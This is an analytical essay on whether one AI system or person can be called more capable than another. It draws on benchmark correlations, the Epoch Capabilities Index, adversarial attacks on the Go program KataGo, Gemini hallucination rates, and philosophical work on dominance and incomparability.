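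Kelly and colleagues built their list of skills from mistakes made by AI models. They sorted social-media posts about silly mistakes into five broad areas, then gathered 500 trial questions from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary reasoning exams. Questions in the broad areas often tested several skills at once, so the team divided the areas into 23 narrower categories, of which 20 remain in the final test. They wrote original questions for that test and kept one only if at least three out of four people got it right and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

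This method finds weaknesses that a human intelligence test would probably miss. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, though people found them easy. Across 19 subcategories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

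The method also biases the list against machines, because it excludes anything that the whole panel did reliably. Even so, the five best models got 96–98% on a single try. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% on the original questions, which make up a quarter of the final test.

A better reason to prefer one division of skills over another is that it predicts performance. Zhou and colleagues studied 15 language models on 63 tasks and found that their demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on unfamiliar tasks. That is a good reason to prefer their scales to an arbitrary list, but another list may predict equally well and still give a different result about whether one system dominates another. A claim of dominance is more convincing if it holds on several lists, including one designed to expose the leader's weaknesses.

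### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' victims

KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go, is far better than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, though most experts had expected him to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move.

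In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This won 99.9% of games, but only against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead.

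The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. With 4,096 search steps (visits) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

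The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No single score for skill at Go can predict all three results. If we split Go into ordinary play and defending rings, KataGo doesn't dominate a competent amateur.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin, playing normally, needed a two-stone head start himself.

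KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against later versions of this repair and against two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training that alternated between KataGo and an attacker. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network.

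| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training, newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training, final attacker from those rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attackers in the table all used variations on the ring. More search helped in some cases. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program to resist any one fixed attack takes little compute, but the next attacker finds a variation that looks to a person like much the same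 trick.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who first developed KataGo, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, prefers "typically superhuman".

### Average, best case and worst case

Wu's distinction applies to any skill on which performance varies, and Kelly and colleagues measure it. Each model in their study answered every question six times. If a model was right five times, its average score on that question is 5/6, or about 83%. Its best-case score is the probability that at least one of four answers chosen from the six is right, which is 100%. Its worst-case score is the probability that all four are right. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and five of them exclude the wrong answer, so the worst-case score is 5/15, or about 33%.

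The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but need the same skill. The strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each question in a family four times. This is the product of the four questions' worst-case scores. One wrong answer in a model's 24 attempts at a family lowers its score for that family from 100% to 33%.

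The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% for getting at least one of the 16 answers right, but that test is easy to pass because a right answer to any of the four questions is enough.

The choice of measure can change both the ranking and the size of the gaps between systems. GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol on the average and worst-case scores for single questions, but Sol was ahead on the best-case score, by 98.4% to 97.9%. These differences between Astra and Sol are within the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure.

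Many of the weaknesses are limited to a single question. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but answered the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. Even a list with a separate entry for each family would hide these weaknesses.

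Kelly and colleagues didn't test how consistent people are. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, they would get 16 in a row about 21% of the time. The same calculation gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 70%, well below its actual 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. People's mistakes may be concentrated too, so 21% is probably too low, but nobody knows whether people would score above the models' 86%.

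The appropriate score depends on what the agent is for. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away bad attempts, so the best case matters most. The average is a reasonable guide for sorting a large pile of photographs, where each mistake does about the same harm. The worst case matters when one mistake ruins the whole job, or when an opponent can choose the situation.

A worst-case score also depends on how hard someone looks for failures. Kelly and colleagues looked at 16 answers per family. Wang and colleagues spent the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on one graphics processor training their ring attacker against copies of KataGo that couldn't learn from their losses. Nobody can do that to a human player, so people may have weaknesses that no one has found. The comparison is fairer for weaknesses that are already known, such as the ring attack, which novices can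 easily learn to defend against.

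## What measured skill profiles of AI systems look like

Dominance is common among agents when those better at one skill tend to be better at the others, and this is largely true of AI models. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) rank the models that took them. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73. The correlation is almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

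With a rank correlation of 0.73, the earlier formula for two agents drawn at random gives just under a 40% chance that one model dominates the other on ten benchmarks, compared with 0.2% for independent skills. But random pairs include models released years apart. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Scores probably correlate less among models of the same age, which would make dominance between them rarer.

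### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method to put all models on one scale. Epoch uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. The method had to handle missing data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so many pairs of models had few tests in common.

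Their method is similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The theory usually works with individual questions. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab describes each test-taker by an ability, and each question by its difficulty, its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones) and how easy it is to guess. Epoch applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, using this formula:

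expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The capability belongs to the model, and the difficulty and slope belong to the benchmark. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For a model with a capability of 140, the calculation has three steps:

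1. Subtract the difficulty from the capability. WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4, so the difference is −5.4.
2. Multiply by the slope. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, which gives about −0.43.
3. Apply the S-curve. σ(−0.43) is about 0.39, so the expected score is 39%.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that make the expected scores match the known ones. It publishes a 90% interval for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

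ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has the same difficulty as WeirdML but a steeper slope.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 140 should do better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should do the reverse. The formula therefore allows each model to have an uneven profile. But Epoch's statistical model permits only positive slopes, so the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability. For any two models with different capabilities, the expected scores of the more capable one therefore strictly dominate those of the other.

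The formula guarantees this result whatever the data, so a higher place on the index is no evidence that one model dominates another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. To test for dominance, we have to look at where actual scores depart from the expected ones.

Two profiles cross only when the misfits are large enough to outweigh the difference in capability. A model at 145 and a rival at 150 have expected scores 10 points apart on WeirdML and 24 points apart on ARC-AGI. For the weaker model to win on WeirdML, the two models' misfits must together close that 10-point gap. Smaller misfits are enough when the models are closer in capability, as the leading ones usually are. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of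 each other on its original scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the group was within about four months of progress.

The formula fits well overall, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Much of this variation is between weak old models and strong new ones, though, so the formula could fit this well even if most pairs of leading models had crossing profiles.

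On two of the benchmarks that fit badly, Claude and Gemini models departed from their expected scores in opposite directions. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models beat their expected scores and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. Epoch AI warns that, in an extreme case, a highly specialised model may rank low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

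Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model at 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Another model at 157 on both would be ahead overall and behind in mathematics. The separate indices can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace.

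### Beyond the general factor

Principal component analysis is a way to look for patterns like these without assuming an S-curve. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is another measure of general capability. The second, much smaller component gives positive weights to benchmarks of agentic skill (the ability to work through long tasks by using software) and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark. The five models that score highest on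 this component are all Claude models, which explains the title, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. If two models have the same general capability, we would expect the one that scores higher on the second component to be better at agentic tasks and the other to be better at vision and mathematics.

The evidence for this second component is not strong. Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, and found that the second was only borderline significant and the later ones were consistent with noise. Epoch also had to fill in each model's missing scores from the five models with the most similar results, which probably hides some unusual strengths and weaknesses.

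Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) estimates that the largest factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts that share at almost 70% and finds up to two further factors larger than chance would produce.

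The share of variance explained by the first component also depends on when the models came out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked four benchmarks over time. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The drop may mean that models became more specialised, but the later group has only four models.

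A single general factor can summarise a set of models quite well even when, in most pairs, neither model dominates the other. Suppose that ten benchmarks all have the same correlation with each other. If the first principal component explains 75% of the variance, that correlation is about 0.72, and one of two randomly chosen models dominates the other about 37% of the time. If it explains half the variance, the correlation is about 0.44 and one model dominates roughly 15% of the time.

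### Why scores rise together

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each of them. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the training.

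The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned mainly by predicting the next word of web text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores, but they have different implications for untested skills. In the deep world, a model that beats another on ten varied benchmarks will probably win on an eleventh. In the contingent world it might lose, because its developer may not have trained it for that skill.

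Epoch treats the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence. But developers might spend this way even if such training also improved other skills, so the spending doesn't settle the question either.

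A better test would be to write a benchmark for some unusual skill and see whether models' scores on it follow their general capability. But people outside the AI companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. There is also a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. I suspect most people would guess the truth lies somewhere between the two worlds, but we can't tell where from the benchmark data.

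### Putting people on the same scale

A single capability scale fits AI models much better than it fits people. Most people score almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't represent this difference because it would rank people either above a model on both benchmarks or below it on both.

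In August and September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four skills and included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their model predicts a test-taker's score on each benchmark by comparing a weighted sum of the four skills with the benchmark's difficulty, then applying an S-curve that starts at the score someone would get by guessing. Because the weights are all positive, a test-taker with higher values on all four skills should score higher on every benchmark. If each of two test-takers is stronger on some skills, either can score higher on benchmarks that rely on its strengths.

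The researchers had very little data for such a detailed model. They had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. When they ran the estimation repeatedly on the data alone, the runs split between two different sets of skills. They added two assumptions to get a stable answer:

- Some groups of people are at least as good as others on every skill. For example, experts in a field are at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members.
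- A new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the one before it, although the data can override this.

The first assumption is weak dominance. It may well be true of these groups, but the researchers put it into the model, so the results can't confirm it.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills. The four-skill model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. The table shows how the best AI models compared with people in six of the ten runs.

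| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, hazardous biology and chemistry, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic skill | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
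| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had tested current models |

The best AI models and human experts were each better at some skills. The models led by a wide margin on science tests. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. On questions about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But these tests reward broad recall. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in another field scored only 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, slightly worse than guessing. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is better than a scientist at doing science.

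The positions of the human groups are much less certain. The other four runs placed them differently, mainly on agentic skill, and fit the data equally well. In those runs, the best AI models were still below average people on abstract puzzles but close to passing every group on agentic skill. Some human scores also come from very few people. The score for average people on visual physics came from three volunteers, and the skilled generalists' score on a set of hard mathematics problems came from one computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

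The researchers also extended recent trends to estimate when AI models would catch up with humans. In the six majority runs, the best models match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. They pass committees of experts on agentic skill by mid-2027. These dates assume that progress continues at its recent rate, and the 95% intervals extend several years later. Each date is for one skill, so together they don't give a single date on which AI reaches human level.

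The data predate several important releases, including the Gemini 4 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The experts' lead on puzzles has probably shrunk since August and may be gone. In the newer test by Kelly and colleagues, the five best models outscored people working alone, but AI models were still weak at counting objects. These results therefore don't show that AI models dominate people either.

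### Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon

Two of the models released that autumn are a detailed example of a crossing. Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, nine more than Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The index is a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

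One of the nine tests, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm reports the share that the model answers correctly and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A combined score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is right and wrong equally often, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

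| | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48% | 58% |
| Wrong answers | 2% | 5% |
| Declined to answer | 50% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% |
| Combined score | 46 | 54 |

The figures for wrong and declined answers can be calculated from the share of right answers and the hallucination rate. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% applies to the 42% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 5% of all the questions wrong.

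Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon, but it guessed nearly three times as often when it lacked the answer. Their profiles cross if the list of skills separates factual knowledge from declining to guess, but Carbon is ahead if the list has only the combined score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives right answers a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Carbon's 10-point gain on the first adds one point to its index score, and its 7-point loss on the second subtracts about a third of a point.

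Differences in reasoning effort don't seem to explain these results. Artificial Analysis tested both models at their "high" effort setting, which was the highest available for Argon. The models had identical prices per token, and their average cost per task across the index was almost the same, at $7.76 for Carbon and $7.68 for Argon.

Comparing scores from different versions of a test can put two models in the wrong order. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published when that model came out, gives Argon a hallucination rate of 15%, but this comes from an older version of AA-Omniscience. On the version that both models took, Argon's rate is 4% and Carbon's is 11%. Comparing Carbon's 11% with Argon's older 15% would wrongly suggest that Carbon guesses less than Argon.

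Carbon ranked first on the index when it came out, but it had the highest score on only four of the nine tests. It scored lower than xAI's Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, so it did not dominate these models even though it ranked above them overall.

### Testing for dominance

A difference between two scores may be due to chance, since a different sample of questions could have given a different result. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Carbon's and Argon's hallucination rates. Carbon gave about 139 wrong answers on the 1,260 questions it failed to get right, and Argon gave about 62 on 1,560. The rates differ by 7 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is about 1 point.

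The profiles of Carbon and a later Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cross much less convincingly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon, at its "xhigh" effort setting, one point above Carbon on the index. On GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, Neon scored 28.0% at that setting and Carbon scored 28.4%. Strictly speaking, Neon therefore doesn't dominate Carbon, but the difference is only two of the 500 attempts each model made.

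At the lower "high" setting, Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, well ahead of Carbon. This crossing would disappear if we used Neon's best score from either setting on each test, as Epoch did in its principal component analysis. But the resulting profile might not match Neon's at any one setting, and a user has to choose a setting before seeing which one does better.

To show that one model dominates another, a tester has to establish a lead on every skill where the two differ. Suppose model A is better than model B on all ten skills in a list, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, a common target when researchers plan studies. If the tests are independent, the chance of detecting all ten leads is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

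The next table shows how this depends on the size of A's true lead, measured in standard errors and assumed to be the same on every test. A test "detects" the lead if A scores more than 1.645 standard errors higher, the usual one-sided 5% threshold.

| True lead on each test | A scores higher on all ten | Tests detect all ten leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 18% | almost never |
| 2 standard errors | 79% | 1% |
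| 2.5 standard errors | 94% | 11% |
| 3.7 standard errors | 99.9% | 82% |

In the first row, A dominates B, but the published scores would show crossing profiles 82% of the time. In the third, A would probably come first on all ten tests, but the tester could rarely rule out chance on all of them. Raising the probability of doing so from 11% to about 80% takes roughly twice as many questions on every test, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

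Many benchmarks are too small to detect modest leads. If two models each get about half the answers right on a 1,000-question test, and their errors are independent, the true lead has to be about 5.6 points for an 80% chance of detection. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks, and each model attempts them three times. For the same chance of detection there, the lead has to be at least 12 points, and as much as 22 if a model that fails a task once always fails it again. Comparing the models task by task can reduce the lead needed when both tend to fail the same tasks.

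Ties also make dominance hard to test. If A is far better than B on nine skills and exactly equal on the tenth, A dominates B. But B will score higher on the tenth test about half the time, and no finite test can prove that two abilities are exactly equal. A tester can show at most that any deficit in A is probably small.

Testing many skills can also make two profiles appear to cross when they don't. If models A and B are equally good at ten skills and a tester checks each skill for a lead by B at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will show a lead that isn't real. The tester can guard against this by using a stricter threshold, such as 0.5% for each test. A claim that A leads on all ten skills doesn't need this correction, because A must pass every test. If the models are equally good at even one skill, A can pass that test only by luck.

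Noise is a particular problem when a benchmark is too easy for the models. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. Under Epoch's formula, models at 165 and 175 have expected scores of 98.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so a few faulty questions could reverse their order. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same models have expected scores of about 83% and 91%.

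## Whether overall superiority requires dominance

Few people would deny that an agent that dominates another is more capable. It is less clear whether an agent must dominate another to be more capable overall. If it must, being worse at even one skill rules out superiority, and we could rarely call one strong agent superior to another.

### The case for requiring dominance

Any looser standard needs a judgement about how much each skill matters, and people disagree about that. A theorem that Weymark proved in 1984 turns this into a formal argument. It belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent". For component skills, the conditions are:

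- A score shows only who is better at a skill. The size of a lead means nothing, and nobody can compare leads on different skills.
- Every skill counts equally.
- The ranking of two agents depends only on their own scores, whatever those scores are.
- If X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. Some pairs may stay unranked.
- Agents that tie on every skill rank equally, and an agent that dominates another ranks above it.

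Dominance is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions. Counting the skills on which each agent leads would rank A (90, 90, 30) above B (65, 65, 65) by two to one, but this method can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats a third agent C, and C beats A.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject the condition that every skill counts equally. Fairness is a reason to treat voters alike, but it doesn't apply to skills. The condition on scores is also too strict for many tests. An agent that completes 90% of a set of tasks completes 25 more in every hundred than one that completes 65%, and the size of that difference is meaningful. The theorem is a good argument for dominance only when we know very little about the skills.

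Dominance also supports predictions about tasks that nobody has foreseen. Suppose A dominates B, and getting better at a listed skill never makes an agent worse at a task. Then A will do at least as well as B on any task that depends only on the listed skills. If instead each agent leads on some skills, someone may later need a task done that uses only a skill on which A trails. But the guarantee doesn't apply to tasks that depend on unlisted skills, and no agent can dominate another that behaves differently when every computable task is included. People also usually require less than dominance. A hospital can judge one doctor more capable than another without believing that she would do better with every possible patient.

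A third argument is that opponents look for weaknesses. KataGo was far better than any human at ordinary Go, yet it lost almost every game to a program that amateurs could beat. A machine that trails people on one skill might lose to them in the same way.

An agent can still be exploited by a rival it dominates. A dominates C, which scores (60, 55, 25). Suppose the second skill is deceiving others and the third is noticing deception. C is even worse than A at noticing deception, but it may still fool A, which scores only 30 on that skill. An agent that scores 97 at noticing deception is hard to fool, even for a rival that scores 99. To be safe, an agent has to be good enough at the skill an opponent would attack, whether or not the opponent is better at it.

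### Losing at something and still being ahead

Almost everyone would call a person more capable than a dog or a calculator, even though dogs are better at following a scent and calculators are better at arithmetic. If overall superiority required dominance across all skills, that judgment would be wrong.

A defender of dominance could leave smell off the list of skills because it depends more on the nose than the mind. Arithmetic is harder to leave out, but the defender could merge it into mathematics, where a person who can follow a proof might beat a calculator. Merging skills requires weighting them, though, which dominance was meant to avoid. A person could also tie with the calculator by using one, but if we allow that, we should also let a machine that can't write limericks get help from a person who can.

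In these examples, the superior agent loses on a narrow skill and is far ahead on nearly everything else. The examples show that an agent can be superior despite some losses, but they don't show how to compare A and B, which each have a large lead somewhere.

Requiring the superior agent to be strictly better at every skill would be even less reasonable, because even a perfect machine can only draw with a competent adult at tic-tac-toe. The same is true of any test on which people already get full marks. Requiring the agent only to be at least as good avoids this problem. Arbital points out that a superintelligence trying hard to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, but that would be superior performance at a different task from choosing squares.

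### Mozart, Michelangelo and a bad sculptor

Philosophers have studied the same problem in comparisons of value. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other. The difference between music and sculpture can't by itself prevent a comparison, because Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor.

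Whether the comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi counts against requiring dominance depends on which skills are listed. If creativity consists of originality and technical skill, Mozart presumably beats Talentlessi on both and so dominates him. If the list includes composing and sculpting, Talentlessi may be the better sculptor, in which case Mozart is more creative without dominating him. In a clearer example, agent A scores (95, 95, 64) on three skills and agent B scores (65, 65, 65). A doesn't dominate B because it trails by one point on the third skill, but it leads by 30 on each of the others, and it would be strange to deny that A is more capable.

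Chang then imagines improving Talentlessi slightly, in one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that no such small change could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

The dominance rule has the kind of sudden switch that Chang finds implausible. Suppose B's score on the third skill falls while A's profile stays at (90, 90, 30). When that score reaches 31, the two agents are still unranked, although A leads by 25 points on both other skills. When it drops one more point, to 30, A dominates B.

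Chang accepts that such switches can occur when a gain in one respect can't make up for a loss in another. In her example, someone compares outcomes for two people but thinks that one person's welfare can't be weighed against another's. The outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first. Her argument therefore won't persuade someone who thinks that skills can never offset each other, but that person also has to say that the agent with (95, 95, 64) is not more capable than B.

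### The small-improvement argument

If A and B are comparable and neither is more capable, it is tempting to call them equal. The small-improvement argument is a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces versions of it back to the 1950s. For A and B, it goes as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is more capable than the other.
2. A+, which scores (91, 90, 30), is more capable than A.
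3. A+ is not more capable than B.
4. If A and B were equally capable, anything more capable than A would be more capable than B. A+ is not, so A and B are not equally capable.

If "more capable" means "dominates", the first three statements are true. If it means overall capability, statements 1 and 3 are judgements, and any fixed set of weights contradicts at least one of them. For example, if the third skill has a weight of 5/12 and the others share the rest equally, A and B tie at 65, but A+ scores about 65.3 and is more capable than B.

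Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows:

- **Ignorance:** One agent is more capable or they are equal, but we don't know which.
- **Incomparability:** No comparison holds between A and B.
- **Vagueness:** "More capable" has blurred edges, and A and B fall within the blur.
- **Parity:** A and B are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that if an ordinary comparative word such as "healthier" applies to two things at all, either one is healthier or they are equally healthy, even if it is vague which. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to some of their arguments.

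None of these four explanations implies that superiority requires dominance. Someone who believes that A and B are incomparable can still rank the agent with (95, 95, 64) above B. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang denies that two things are incomparable just because one is better in some respects and worse in others. She also insists, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, that a comparison must be with respect to something. Some disagreements about A and B may therefore disappear once people say what they want the agent for.

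Using dominance as the only test can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a company replaces its AI system whenever the current one does not dominate the new one. It could replace A with B, and then B with an agent that scores (89, 90, 30). Each replacement passes the test, but the company ends up with a system that A dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem for someone who keeps switching between careers.

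### What "healthier" has in common with "more capable"

Health depends on several things, including the heart, the muscles and freedom from disease. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, the linguist Galit Sassoon proposed that people are healthy only if they reach some threshold on every dimension of health. She tentatively suggested that "at least as healthy as" works the same way, so that one person must at least match another on every dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this would leave far too many people unranked. On this view, a marathon runner with a stiff shoulder would not be healthier than a patient with heart failure whose shoulders move freely.

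A minimum level in every respect is a more plausible requirement for being "healthy" than dominance is for being "healthier". *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives* points out that any life-threatening disease puts a person's health below every plausible standard, however healthy they are otherwise. A serious weakness might similarly disqualify an agent from being generally capable. But avoiding such a weakness only requires a minimum level in each skill, which an agent can reach without matching its rivals in every skill.

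D'Ambrosio and Hedden think there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. If one person comes out healthier on every acceptable way of combining the dimensions of health, that person is definitely healthier. If the acceptable ways disagree, it is vague who is healthier.

Suppose we accept any weight from 1/4 to 1/2 for the third skill, with the other two sharing the rest equally. Some of these weights put A first and others put B first, so it is vague which is more capable. The extra point that turns A into A+ only raises the weight at which the two systems tie from about 0.417 to 0.421, so it is also vague whether A+ is more capable than B. But if A's third score rose from 30 to 41, A would be ahead on every acceptable weighting, even though it would still trail B by 24 points on that skill and would need 65 to dominate B.

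Dominance requires all non-decreasing aggregate scores to agree, including one that counts only the third skill. For overall superiority, it seems enough that the reasonable scores agree. But somebody has to decide which scores are reasonable, and that boundary will be vague too.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

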